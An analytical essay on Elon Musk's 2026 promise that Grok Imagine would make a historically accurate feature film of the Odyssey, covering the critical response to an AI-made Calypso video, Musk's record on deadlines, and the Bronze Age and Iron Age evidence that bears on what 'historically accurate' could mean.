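Seedance had a clear lead of 80 points over Grok. By the Elo formula, viewers should prefer Seedance's video about 61% of the time and Grok's about 39%. Grok had also lost its price advantage, since two of the three generators ranked above it were cheaper. The five-point gap to HappyHorse is too small to mean much.

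Grok was further behind on video made from text. Generators from ByteDance, Alibaba, Google and Kling held the top seven places on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in mid-June. Version 1.5 couldn't yet work from text alone, so only Grok's older model could have competed. Google's Veo 3.1 also offered 4K resolution, which has four times as many pixels as 1080p.

Seedance can also produce several shots, with the cuts between them, in a single run, which helps filmmakers keep characters and settings the same, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. A director free to choose any tool in the autumn of 2026 would have had good reasons to consider alternatives to Grok, but Musk had promised a film made by Grok Imagine.

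In early November, about two weeks after Episode 1 came out, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The tool stayed open to the public and a few employees remained to maintain it, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. It added that the company is now putting its resources into AI coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. The layoffs needn't stop the film, because Wonder Studios and Walker can keep using the generator as it is, but a much better version is now less likely to arrive before the deadline.

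## The promise of July 2026 and the first responses

At about 10:40 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 21 July, Musk wrote that Grok Imagine would "make a full-length movie" of the *Odyssey* by the end of the year that would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". A three-minute AI-generated video of Odysseus and Calypso appeared below the text. Raw Story dates the promise to Tuesday night and CNN's *Elon Musk says his Grok Imagine AI platform will make 'historically accurate'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday, because it was already 4:40 a.m. on Wednesday in Paris and Berlin.

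The AI film was Musk's second plan for an *Odyssey* that evening. Another X user had suggested giving Mel Gibson $100 million to film the poem with "painstakingly historically accurate ships, armour, weapons, and casting" and all the dialogue in Homeric Greek, the poetic dialect of the epics. Musk replied, "I'm down." The idea had some precedent, since Gibson had directed *The Passion of the Christ* in Aramaic, Hebrew and Latin. *Elon Musk's AI Odyssey Plans Blasted by Doctor Strange Director* (Basu, 2026) found no public comment from Gibson or Musk's team.

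The two posts were 9 minutes and 59 seconds apart, according to the times encoded in their X identification numbers. Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?* (2026) correctly reported a gap of ten minutes, while CNN reported a gap of hours. Gizmodo took the quick switch as a sign that Musk had simply chosen the lazier option. He may have, but he had been predicting AI-made films for months.

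The suggestion about Gibson was also much more precise than Musk's promise, which kept only the words "historically accurate" from it. Archaeologists can compare a film's ships and armour with surviving objects and pictures, and anyone can hear whether the actors are speaking Greek.

### The Calypso video

The video must consist of at least 12 separate clips, and probably many more, because Grok Imagine limits each clip to 15 seconds, though most press reports call the whole video a clip. In the main scene, as Shepparton News describes it, Odysseus pleads with Calypso to let him go home. The video also shows Odysseus in gold armour on a beach with a fleet at anchor behind him, men at the oars of a galley, the Sirens singing and dancing, and the god Hermes with wings.

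David Thompson, who runs the Heavy Pulp account, made the video, as well as the two June trailers. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk was quoting a Heavy Pulp post, which came with a thread on how the video was produced. Some other reports omitted Thompson's role. Gizmodo, for example, called the video "made by Grok". Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* (2026) credited Heavy Pulp and said the video didn't appear to be part of the promised film.

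SpaceXAI's known role is promotional. Its June announcement featured Thompson's *Odyssey* trailer, and Tomorrow's World Today reproduces a post in which the company's X account called the trailer "worthy of the big screen". So the company knew Thompson's work well, and it may have helped with early access or free use of the generator. But coverage of the July video mentions no commission or payment. Most likely, Thompson made the July video independently and Musk used it as an advertisement.

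Loupia (2026) reported in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* that Episode 1, which appeared in October, was credited to Dev Walker and Wonder Studios. Neither name had come up in July, and Thompson might have seemed the obvious person to make the film after the exchange with Musk in June.

### What would count as keeping the promise

Musk's sentence contains five conditions, and the film has to meet all of them.

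- Grok Imagine makes it. No generator can yet deliver a feature without people, and Musk's own example was a person's work with the tool. A fair reading lets people write, choose and edit, but requires the pictures to come from Grok Imagine. Footage from a rival such as Seedance would break this condition. Music and voices from elsewhere are a harder case.
- It is full-length. The Academy counts a film as a feature if it runs for more than 40 minutes, but cinema audiences expect about 90 minutes or more. A 45-minute *Odyssey* could call itself a feature under the Academy's definition and would still look like an evasion next to Nolan's 173 minutes.
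- It is historically accurate. This is the hardest condition to check, because the answer depends on which history a film about a legendary king ought to match.
- It is true to the art of Homer. Anyone can compare a film's plot with the poem's. "Art" could also cover the way Homer tells the story, such as starting near the end and leaving Odysseus to narrate his own adventures, and a film could include every event and still lose that.
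- It is finished before the year ends. Musk gave himself 163 days, up to 31 December. He wrote "make" and not "release", but nobody could check a finished film that SpaceXAI kept to itself.

The film's length and date are easy to check. The other conditions are open to interpretation, so Musk and his critics could watch the same film in January and disagree about whether he had kept his promise.

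Musk's July promise set no condition about quality. Within hours, one X user pointed out that "he did not say it was going to be good". If the promise is taken literally, a tedious 90-minute film would fulfil it, while even a superb half-hour film would be too short. In October 2025, by contrast, Musk had forecast something "watchable".

Musk also didn't explain the production process, the exact length, how the characters would stay consistent, or whether the film would have a commercial release, as Mullick (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says Grok will make a full-length 'Odyssey' film*. He named no budget, writer or director either. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) listed things a feature needs besides pictures, including a screenplay, voice performances, music and editing. The headline uses "is making", but Musk wrote only that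 Grok "will make" the film, and there was no public sign in July that anyone had started.

The most important gap in Musk's promise is that it doesn't specify how much of the work people would do. The film could be made by two people typing prompts for a month, or a hundred artists could spend the autumn repairing it frame by frame. The repaired film might look better, but it would be much weaker evidence of what Grok Imagine can do, whereas the two-person version would be remarkable evidence.

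### Grok's own forecast

The next morning an X user asked the chatbot Grok about the odds. The reply came 38 seconds later, going by the posts' identification numbers, and began with "Low odds". It described Grok Imagine's short scenes as already impressive, but called 90 or more minutes of continuous, coherent storytelling "a steep technical climb". It added that the film, if released, might score about 80 to 88 on Rotten Tomatoes.

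Raw Story's headline called this a fact-check, but the claim was about the future and could not yet be checked. There is no reason to think that the chatbot had access to inside information about the company's plans. It produced a plausible paragraph from public material. The reason in that paragraph is sound, though, and several journalists gave the same one. Tom's Guide wrote that today's generators still struggle to keep characters and places consistent across thousands of shots.

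The guess at a score is much weaker because few critics had reviewed a feature of this kind by July. Calling a film unlikely is consistent with expecting good reviews if it appears, since a company might release it only if it's good. But SpaceXAI could also release a bad film to meet the deadline.

### Scott Derrickson's attack

The best-known early critic is Scott Derrickson, who directed Marvel's *Doctor Strange*. He wrote on X that Musk knew nothing about cinema and "stopped reading in his 20s", and that "his opinions on art are worthless". When another user objected that no one's opinion on art is worthless, Derrickson answered, "Great art says otherwise." His original post is no longer on X.

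Derrickson's post dates from about 3:50 p.m. in New York on 21 July, nearly seven hours before Musk's, so it can't have been a response to the promise, as Basu presented it. Basu also presented it as a rejection of the idea that automated tools can replace filmmaking, but it doesn't mention AI. The Daily Beast correctly described it as a reaction to the months of complaints about Nolan's casting. Derrickson may well dislike AI films too, but his post isn't evidence about whether Grok Imagine could make one.

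### Earplugs and oars

Critics found more to fault in the Calypso video. Morrison (2026), in *Elon Musk's Awful The Odyssey Movie Clip*, an article for the film site ComingSoon, pointed to the neon orange earplugs worn by Odysseus and his men, the rowing benches running along the length of the galley, and a song-and-dance number by women in yellow, presumably the Sirens. Gizmodo noted that the rowers' hands weren't on the oars and the oars weren't in the water. Digital Camera World added a medieval-looking sword, Roman-looking helmets, and water flowing over Odysseus's back against the direction of the sea.

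These faults have different causes, and some would be much easier to fix than others. A sword or helmet of the wrong period is a design mistake that someone with a reference image of the right object could correct before generating anything. The earplugs may appear because generators work by association, and most captioned footage of people plugging their ears presumably shows modern foam. A more careful prompt might have prevented this, and a careful editor would certainly have cut the shot.

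The rowers and the backward water are a problem with movement, which historical research would not solve. The user can generate the shot again, hide the fault with a closer view, or wait for a better generator. None of these is very hard for one shot, but a film about a sea voyage would need many shots of rowing.

Digital Camera World also caught a mistake in the story. In Homer, Odysseus blocks his crew's ears with beeswax but leaves his own open, and has the men tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. With his ears plugged, he would have no reason to be tied up and nothing to tempt him. This error is worse than the orange foam, and a person probably made it, since someone had to describe or at least approve the scene.

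Morrison went further and concluded that AI films will fail, partly because generators can make only a few seconds of realistic video at a time. Ordinary films also cut often, so that limit matters less than the difficulty of making hundreds of short shots consistent with one another. Morrison also expected an AI feature to cost far more than a Hollywood blockbuster, but gave no figures. Footage from Grok Imagine is cheap, so the claim could be true only if the cost of human labour were enormous.

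RedShark News' *Elon Musk claims Grok will make a 'historically accurate' Odyssey* was perhaps the most telling of the hostile reviews, because the site covers film and video production and can compare the video with other AI work. It called the video "poor even by AI movie-making standards". Thompson's June trailer, made with much the same tool, had impressed even some sceptics with its steady faces. The July video may have fared worse because it had the harder task of sustaining a conversation between two people, and Gizmodo found its dialogue stilted. Two videos by one maker are too few to be sure, but the comparison is discouraging for anyone planning a 90-minute film.

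It would still be unfair to judge the film by the video, because SpaceXAI could hire a historian, a writer and a bigger team, and the next update to Grok Imagine was ten days away. The video reflects worse on Musk's judgement, since he chose it to go with the words "historically accurate". Either he hadn't noticed the earplugs or he didn't think they mattered.

### Would the film be a fair test?

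The press showed little enthusiasm for the film itself. In June, *Elon Musk's xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan's Odyssey* reported that unnamed supporters believed tools like Grok would let independent creators make ambitious films without a studio's budget. In July, those who called the film a useful test were mostly journalists who had doubts about it. Mullick thought it would be a prominent test of whether current systems could sustain a feature-length film. Tom's Guide advised caution about the date but said a watchable, coherent feature would be one of the biggest milestones in AI video so far.

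Film Stories' *Elon Musk absolutely should make his AI version of The Odyssey* reached a similar conclusion sarcastically. It urged Musk to go ahead so that the world could have a "like-for-like comparison of the same story", and made clear which film it expected to win.

The comparison has some merit, because both films would adapt the same poem in the same year, so differences in quality couldn't be blamed on different stories. But it wouldn't isolate the effect of the generator, since Nolan also had $250 million, famous actors and years of preparation. If the AI film turned out dull, the cause might be the script, the rush or Grok Imagine, and viewers couldn't easily tell which. A good film would be more informative than a bad one, because a single success would show that a good AI-made film is possible. A failure by Musk's team in 163 days would leave open what a better team could do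 in two years, or with another generator.

Erik Barmack, in *Elon Musk's 'Odyssey' and the Coming Mockbuster Wave*, thought Musk's film didn't need to be better than Nolan's. On this view it is a mockbuster, a cheap film timed to profit from the publicity for an expensive one, and it can benefit from the $125 million that Universal was spending on marketing. The timing of the promise, five days after Nolan's premiere in cinemas, fits this view. If the aim was to draw attention to Grok Imagine, Musk had already got a good deal of it without a film by the morning of 22 July.

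Others doubted that the public wanted such a film. Nolan had told the *Telegraph*, in remarks quoted by RedShark News, that young people recognise "AI slop" quickly because it comes from an online world they know well. He didn't dismiss the technology entirely, but thought it had reached cinema at the wrong moment, just as audiences were turning back to things that looked real. The columnist Michelle Goldberg took up the point, noting that several artificial-looking films, including *Supergirl* and the live-action *Moana*, had flopped while the low-budget horror films *Obsession* and *Backrooms* were hits.

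Goldberg's examples are suggestive, but films flop for many reasons, and a film can look artificial without being AI-generated. Musk also didn't promise that people would like his film. An unpopular *Odyssey* would be poor publicity, but it could still fully keep his promise.

### Musk's record with deadlines

Gizmodo ended its article by noting that in October 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan he would demonstrate a flying car by the end of that year. He had not done so by July 2026. One missed date proves little, but Musk has made many dated forecasts about his companies, and some of the best known can now be checked against what happened.

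| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York (2016) | End of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the trip in time |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis are on the road (2019) | 2020 | A small service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 |
| The Falcon Heavy rocket makes its first flight (2011) | 2013 | It flew in February 2018 |
| Tesla builds a giant battery in South Australia (2017) | 100 days from signing | Tesla finished in about two months |

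Musk's self-driving forecasts were the least accurate. Tesla's robotaxi service, which carries paying passengers without a driver, opened in Austin about five years late, with a handful of cars and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each. Musk had expected software to solve the remaining problems quickly because the cars could already handle most of a journey, but the last few rare situations turned out to require most of the work.

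SpaceX's Falcon Heavy reached orbit on its first attempt, about five years behind schedule. The company's astronaut flights were also late. The target under NASA's 2014 contract was 2017, and the first crew flew in May 2020. That was still four years ahead of Boeing, which had won a contract for the same job at the same time.

Tesla kept its battery promise with weeks to spare, but Musk had made it under unusual terms. South Australia would have got the battery free if Tesla had missed the date, and the 100 days began only once the contract was in place, when Tesla had already installed about half of the battery. The *Odyssey* promise had no penalty, and the time allowed for it began before anyone had announced a director.

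The table can't give a success rate, because these are famous cases and people remember spectacular misses better than routine successes. It does suggest that Musk often delivers some version of what he announced, but years later than he said he would. Grok Imagine's delays have been shorter, with 1080p video arriving about three months late.

A film should be easier to deliver than a robotaxi or a battery in one respect, because a bad scene can't injure anyone and no regulator has to approve it. SpaceXAI could declare the film finished on 30 December, whatever its state. But the project also resembles self-driving cars, where short demonstrations looked good early on and the remaining difficulty was stringing thousands of them together without a serious mistake. RedShark News raised a more ordinary risk, that Musk would get bored and move on.

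There doesn't seem to have been a prediction market where people could bet on whether Musk would keep his promise, so his record and the state of the generator were the best guides in July. Both pointed to something shorter or later than he had promised. By 23 October, 94 of his 163 days had passed, and the public had seen the seven minutes that Quiroz-Gutierrez reviewed.

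## What "historically accurate" can mean for the Odyssey

Musk didn't say which history his film would match. A designer could reasonably aim at any of these:

- Homer's text. The film shows what Homer describes, even where no real society ever looked like that.
- The Late Bronze Age, from about 1600 to 1100 BC. The best-known ancient date for the fall of Troy is 1184 BC, so modern readers usually set the story here. Archaeologists call the Greeks of this period Mycenaeans, after the palace at Mycenae.
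- The early Iron Age, from about 1100 to 700 BC. In these centuries singers worked the stories into something like the present poem, for audiences who used iron and had no palaces.

A film can't satisfy all of them at once, because they call for different weapons, different houses and even different funerals.

### Helmets, iron and funerals

In Book 10 of the *Iliad*, Odysseus borrows a helmet for a night raid on the Trojan camp. It is a leather cap with felt in the middle and rows of white boar's tusks around the outside. Mycenaean warriors wore such helmets, and several survive in museums. This is the only undisputed description of a real Bronze Age object in either Homeric epic, according to Tales of Times Forgotten's *An Ancient Historian’s Breakdown of Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). The type went out of use centuries before anyone wrote the poem down, so either singers passed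 on the description or one of them had seen an heirloom. Homer also treats the helmet as an antique and names its earlier owners, including Odysseus's grandfather, who stole it.

Putting the tusk helmet on Odysseus would fit both the Bronze Age and the *Iliad*, but Homer's own audience would never have seen a man wearing one. It would also depart from the *Odyssey*, where he fights the suitors in a helmet with a horsehair crest. Some online critics concluded that Nolan's crested helmets were wrong because the tusk helmet was right. Claire Lyons, a curator at the Getty Villa, answered them in Migdol and Suaya's *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey* (2026). A carved sealstone from a Bronze Age grave at Pylos shows a warrior grabbing his opponent by the crest of his helmet.

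Homer's use of iron is too modern for the Bronze Age. In Book 16 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells Telemachus to hide the weapons kept in the hall and to explain that drunken suitors might hurt one another, since "iron itself draws a man on". The proverb uses "iron" to mean weapons, which makes sense only for people who fought with iron, yet nearly every sword and spear in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* is bronze. The axe heads in Penelope's contest are also iron. When Odysseus blinds the Cyclops, the eye hisses like a hot axe plunged into cold water, which is how smiths harden iron, not bronze. Calypso gives Odysseus a bronze axe to build his raft, however, so *Tales of Times Forgotten* exaggerates in claiming that Homer's ordinary tools are always iron.

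The classicist Peter Gainsford noted on his blog, Kiwi Hellenist (2016), that iron was only starting to come into wide use around 1200 BC. He thinks Homer is full of "false archaism", meaning misplaced old-fashioned details that give a flavour of the past, like the blue woad on the medieval Scots in *Braveheart*. Homer's bronze weapons may be partly an example of this, and they may also be there because bronze was the more prestigious metal. Gainsford concedes that other Homer specialists explain his examples differently.

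Funerals are harder to compromise on than helmets, because Homer's heroes burn their dead, while Mycenaeans usually laid bodies unburnt in family tombs that they reopened for later burials. In Book 12, Odysseus's crew burn Elpenor, a young sailor who fell off Circe's roof, then raise a mound and plant his oar on top. Cremation became common in parts of Greece only after the palaces had fallen. One of the closest matches to a Homeric funeral comes from Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, where around 950 BC mourners put a man's ashes in a bronze vessel, buried horses near him and raised a mound. A director has to choose between filming Elpenor's funeral as Homer describes it and showing a typical Mycenaean burial.

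### Whose society did Homer describe?

A film also has to show how people live, including who rules, who works and how strangers are treated. The historian M. I. Finley argued in *The World of Odysseus* (1954) that the society in the poems is too coherent to be an invention. Its basic unit is a great man's household. Leaders win allies with gifts and hospitality, every gift creates an obligation, and a king holds his position only while he is strong enough to defend it. Finley thought these customs, unlike the monsters, came from a real society of the tenth and ninth centuries BC that later singers still remembered.

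Anthony Snodgrass, an archaeologist, replied in 1974 that no single society was likely to have had all these customs. Homer's bridegrooms sometimes pay for a bride and sometimes receive a dowry with her, which Snodgrass took as a sign that singers had mixed the customs of several centuries. In 1986 the historian Ian Morris argued that oral poets adapt a story to each audience, so the society in the poems should mostly be that of the eighth century BC. Finley's critics disagree about the date, but they agree with him that the poems don't depict the world of the Mycenaean palaces.

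A few writers still find more of the Bronze Age in Homer. Eric Cline, an archaeologist at George Washington University, has argued that the *Iliad* contains enough Mycenaean features to count, to some degree, as a portrayal of that age. Gainsford's post on Kiwi Hellenist (2026) is an "adversarial fact-check" of Cline's book. Dunn, in *I'm an expert on ancient Greece*, also treats the *Odyssey* as a view of Bronze Age life. Her opening example is a gold cup with birds on its handles, which Heinrich Schliemann excavated from a grave and connected with the cup of Nestor, an old king in both poems. But Nestor's cup in Homer has four handles with two doves at each, while the real cup has two handles with one bird on each. The resemblance could be a blurred memory or a coincidence.

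The Mycenaeans' own records are much better evidence. Palace scribes kept them on clay tablets in Linear B, a script that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952, recognising the language as Greek. The tablets show that Greek-speaking kingdoms existed in the Late Bronze Age, that their officials counted sheep, chariot wheels and textile workers, and that people there already worshipped Zeus and Poseidon. The names Achilles and Hector also appear, as the names of ordinary people. But the scribes left no stories, and no tablet mentions a war at Troy or a king called Odysseus.

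Homer's kings have no scribes. The only apparent reference to writing in either poem is to some "baleful signs" on a folded tablet in Book 6 of the *Iliad*, and Homer makes them sound strange and sinister. A film in which Penelope's scribes recorded the livestock the suitors ate would be plausible for 1250 BC but foreign to the poem.

Troy was a real city too, in the sense that archaeologists have dug up a fortified town at Hisarlik in north-western Turkey, where later Greeks placed it. People rebuilt it many times, and the excavators number the layers. Schliemann identified Troy II as Homer's city, but that layer is more than a thousand years too old. The Spectator Australia's *Would Grok’s Odyssey be better than Nolan’s?* (2026) wrongly says he chose Troy VIIa. Later archaeologists made the case for VIIa, which burned around 1180 BC and shows signs of fighting. Letters and treaties of the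 Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey, also mention a city called Wilusa, probably Homer's Ilios, and a power called Ahhiyawa, probably his Achaeans.

None of this identifies the attackers. In University at Buffalo's *Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s* (2026), classicist Jackie Murray says that no archaeological evidence proves Greeks destroyed Troy, and that most archaeologists consider the Trojan War more fiction than fact.

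That leaves little evidence for why the war happened. Nolan's Odysseus tells Penelope that Helen is an excuse and that Agamemnon really wants the trade routes. Den of Geek's *The Odyssey* reports that the historian Tristan Hughes loved this line because Troy lay near the sea passage to the Black Sea. Roel Konijnendijk, an Oxford historian of Greek warfare, took the opposite view on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* and warned against "rationalizing" myth in this way. Konijnendijk's view is more convincing, and I suspect most readers of Homer would agree, because the trade explanation replaces a motive that Homer gives with one that nobody in the poems mentions.

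### What Homer's people look like

Homer says less about looks than the quarrel over Nolan's Helen might suggest. These are the lines that matter most in the *Odyssey*:

| Person | Line | Greek | Usual translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 22.227 | *leukolenos* | white-armed |
| Odysseus | 13.399 | *xanthos* (his hair) | fair, tawny |
| Odysseus | 16.175 | *melanchroies* | dark-skinned |
| Odysseus | 16.176 | *kyaneos* (his beard) | dark, blue-black |
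| Eurybates, his herald | 19.246 | *melanochroos*, *oulokarenos* | dark-skinned, woolly-haired |

Athena uses Helen's epithet while scolding Odysseus for fighting the suitors less fiercely than he once fought over Helen. It is a stock phrase of the kind that helped singers fill out a line. Homer uses it most often for the goddess Hera, but also for Penelope's slave women. The archaeologist Michael Shanks argues in *Replaying Homer* (2026) that it stood for beauty in general and didn't describe Helen. This seems slightly too strong, because a stock phrase can still describe someone. When Athena makes Penelope more beautiful in Book 18, she makes her "whiter than sawn ivory". Homer's audience probably did imagine Helen as pale, though the blonde hair comes from later poets such as Sappho.

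But when Athena restores Odysseus's good looks in Book 16, she makes him darker. Greek painters used the same contrast for centuries, giving women white skin and men brown, presumably because high-ranking women stayed indoors while heroes spent their time outside. So these words reflect sex and rank at least as much as ancestry. *Tales of Times Forgotten* finds the description of Odysseus equally compatible with a Black man and with someone who has dark olive skin and curly black hair.

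Eurybates is a stronger case. Odysseus, disguised as a stranger, describes this herald to convince Penelope that he once met her husband. He mentions dark skin and woolly hair, which would prove nothing if every man on Ithaca had them. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus used almost the same pair of words for the Egyptians. An entirely white crew is therefore hard to reconcile with Homer, who adds that Odysseus valued Eurybates above his other companions.

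### Colours and DNA

The Greek colour words are hard to translate because their meanings don't match those of English colour words. *Xanthos* can describe golden hair or a chestnut horse. *Kyaneos* comes from a word for a dark blue material but also describes Hector's hair and the eyebrows of Zeus. *Chloros*, often translated as "green", describes honey, fresh wood and fear. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, concluded in 1858 that Homer's Greeks had a poorly developed sense of colour. Later scholars mostly attribute the difference to vocabulary rather than eyesight, since many of these words describe brightness, shine or freshness as much as hue.

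Odysseus loses fair hair in Book 13 and regains a blue-black beard in Book 16, perhaps partly because singers working with ready-made phrases did not check one book against another. In Books 6 and 23 his curls are "like the hyacinth", and readers still argue over whether Homer meant the flower's colour or its shape. A filmmaker who needs a single reference image of Odysseus has to choose among these descriptions.

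Ancient DNA is evidence only about real Mycenaeans. In 2017, Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues published a study in *Nature* with genetic data from 19 ancient people, including four Mycenaeans from mainland Greece. At least three-quarters of Mycenaean ancestry came from the first farmers of the Aegean and western Anatolia, and a smaller part came from further north and east. The team used known genetic markers to estimate hair and eye colour and found mostly dark hair and brown eyes, as in Bronze Age wall paintings.

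A sample of four people is too small to rule out a fair-haired minority. Skin colour is harder to estimate, but the early farmers widely carried one of the main variants for lighter skin, so the most likely guess is a tone in the Mediterranean range. By the Bronze Age standard, a typical queen of Sparta probably looked like neither Nyong'o nor Diane Kruger, the blonde German actress who played Helen in *Troy*.

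Defenders of Nolan's casting also pointed to trade. Emily Hauser, a classicist at Exeter, told Den of Geek about the Uluburun shipwreck, a fourteenth-century BC ship that carried copper from Cyprus and tin from as far away as Uzbekistan. The cargo shows that Greece wasn't isolated, but it can't show who lived there, because metal can be traded many times before it reaches its destination.

### Judging the July video

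Digital Camera World noted that the medieval-looking sword in Musk's July video has a long guard, a long handle and a circular pommel, and Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* pointed out the video's brush-topped helmets.

| In the video | Homer's text | Late Bronze Age | Early Iron Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval-looking sword | Doubtful | Wrong | Wrong |
| Crests on the helmets | Right | Right | Right |
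| Roman shape of the helmets | Homer is too vague to say | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gold armour | Possible | Possible, if it is bronze | Unlikely before the late 700s BC |
| Benches along the ship | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Homer's swords are bronze, often with silver on the hilt, and he never describes a guard. Some Mycenaean swords had rounded pommels and projecting shoulders above the grip, so those features alone aren't absurd, but the long handle is, because Greek swords of both periods were made for one hand.

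The gold armour has some basis in both Homer and archaeology. In the *Iliad* the Trojan ally Glaucus fights in gold, although real gold armour would be ruinously expensive, and soft and heavy in battle. Newly polished bronze also looks golden, and a Mycenaean grave at Dendra contained a complete suit of bronze plate armour. Such armour is harder to justify in an early Iron Age setting, because archaeologists have found almost no metal body armour from the centuries between the fall of the palaces and the late eighth century.

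The ship is inaccurate by every standard. Homer's rowers sit on crossbeams, as rowers must to face the stern and pull. The fleet behind Odysseus makes sense only in a flashback, because he loses all twelve of his ships before he reaches Calypso. A more careful production would also have to choose a prow. Vase painters of the eighth century BC often drew warships with a projecting point at the waterline, possibly a ram, but Homer never mentions rams, and they would look out of place on a Bronze Age ship.

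Nolan's Viking ship is also more than a thousand years too late. Cline told George Washington University's *Faculty Flicks* (2026) that it "makes no sense", but Lyons thought its tall bow and stern worked well enough for the merchant ships in Bronze Age art.

### What classicists said in 2026

Few classicists seem to have addressed Musk's claim directly. The column in The Spectator Australia did, arguing that a historically accurate *Odyssey* could only be a man in eighth-century dress reciting the whole poem in Greek to a stringed instrument. This works as a joke, but it changes the subject from the story to the performance, and an accurate *Julius Caesar* doesn't have to be set in the Globe Theatre.

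Most of the specialists who commented on Nolan's film dismissed the demand for accuracy. Sander Goldberg (2026), in *The Odyssey Files #2*, didn't much like the film, but answered complaints about text and period by asking "which text?" and "what period?". Katerina Zacharia argued in Loyola Marymount University's *The Online Backlash to Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey Misses the Point* that Homer mixed dimly remembered Bronze Age objects with the Iron Age world of his audience, and that people in every later era have armed his heroes to suit themselves. She said Nolan was doing what the Greek vase painters did when he dressed Odysseus in armour from their time. Hawes (2026), in *The Odyssey is set in a fantasy world*, wrote that the Greeks themselves loved arguing over the truth of Homer's stories and would have enjoyed the current controversy.

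Zacharia's comparison has a limit, because vase painters had no archaeologists to consult and Nolan had plenty. Ilan Davidowitz makes a similar point in *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, on the blog of the Classical Association of New England. He gives up on accuracy and asks for "authenticity", meaning costumes that look like they belong in the Bronze Age even when the details are invented. That would take plenty of bronze, some overlapping bone, big shields and a heavy, imposing outline. He thinks Nolan's Trojans fail badly and *Troy*, the film Musk recommended, does fairly well.

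This is the best argument I know of for caring about the props, and it doesn't depend on the casting dispute. Davidowitz, who sarcastically calls Musk an "eminent classics scholar", wouldn't want to be cited in support of Musk's side. An AI film could also meet his standard fairly cheaply.

The hero's character bothered many classicists more. Daniel Mendelsohn, who defended the casting of Nyong'o, complained of an Odysseus with "no cleverness, no humor, no wily charm", as Italie reported in *‘Everybody’s a sucker for a dog’* (2026). Hauser regretted that the film leaves out a trick from the Cyclops's cave. In Homer, Odysseus says his name is "Nobody", so when the blinded giant shouts that Nobody is hurting him, his neighbours go away. The Greek also puns on *metis*, "cunning", so the joke reflects Odysseus's character. Hauser also regretted that Nolan's Penelope never tests her husband with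 the secret of their bed, and simply runs to him.

Others liked the changes. At a Harvard panel in October, professors praised the guilt that Nolan gave Odysseus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Classics and Film Professors Praise Nolan for Reimagining ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). In Loyola Today's *As ‘The Odyssey’ sparks discourse, a Loyola professor weighs in* (2026), the classicist Leanna Boychenko said that different versions of Odysseus have always existed, so people were wrong to think her colleagues were upset because the film isn't true to the poem.

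### Can "accurate" mean "faithful to the poem"?

Tom's Guide thought Musk was probably promising a film faithful to Homer's descriptions and to the story's ancient Greek setting, without claiming that the events really happened. This reading is sensible, since people call a Sherlock Holmes film accurate when it matches Conan Doyle's stories, without meaning that Holmes existed. It also avoids the conflict between periods, because if Homer puts bronze spears and iron axes in the same house, the film does too. Anyone with a translation can check the film against the poem.

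The surviving manuscripts agree on almost everything a camera could show, so Goldberg's question, "which text?", is not much of an obstacle. Some ancient scholars did think the poem should end at line 296 of Book 23, when Odysseus and Penelope go to bed, and they doubted other passages too.

The main difficulty is that Homer leaves so much out. He never describes the shape of Helen's face or the cut of a sailor's tunic, so the filmmakers would have to choose a period for everything he doesn't mention and keep to it. They would need the archaeologists again for this, but only for the background.

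Length also limits how faithful a film can be. Tales of Times Forgotten estimates that reciting the whole poem takes 16 to 18 hours. A 90-minute film has less than a tenth of that time, so it must cut most of the poem. Its fidelity then depends on what the makers keep and on whether Odysseus is still a charming liar.

Musk's own taste doesn't fit this reading very well. *Troy* leaves out the gods and kills Menelaus during the war, so Telemachus could not have visited him in Sparta ten years later. A film that followed Homer would also have to include the killing of twelve slave women who had slept with the suitors, which Nolan left out. Odysseus orders their deaths after the suitors are dead, and Telemachus hangs them all.

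## Film industry rules on AI in 2026

Nolan is also president of the Directors Guild of America (DGA), a union that the Miami Herald says represents more than 19,500 directors and members of their teams. He took office in September 2025, and the guild reached the first contract of his presidency with the studios on 9 June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026). Musk made his promise six weeks later.

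Nolan discussed AI on 14 July in a podcast with the French journalist Hugo Travers, who asked about comparisons between AI and the Trojan horse. According to Dawn, Nolan called AI "a transparent horse", made of glass, and said business and finance had embraced it while the public rejected it. He doesn't want to ban it. In a longer quotation published at Goldsmiths, the London university, he said people should be sceptical about the motives of those supplying the technology, because "that's when we'll get the best" out of it.

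Nolan's claim that people "disdain" AI describes their attitudes better than their use of it. Grok Imagine's users alone made more than a billion videos in a month, by the company's count, though making a ten-second video for fun is very different from paying to watch a two-hour generated film. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Nolan expects big productions shot on location to survive AI, according to Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*, and his ticket sales are decent evidence for that, at least for his own films.

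### The actors' contract

The directors', actors' and writers' unions agreed to four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got the most detailed terms on AI, and Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting members approved them.

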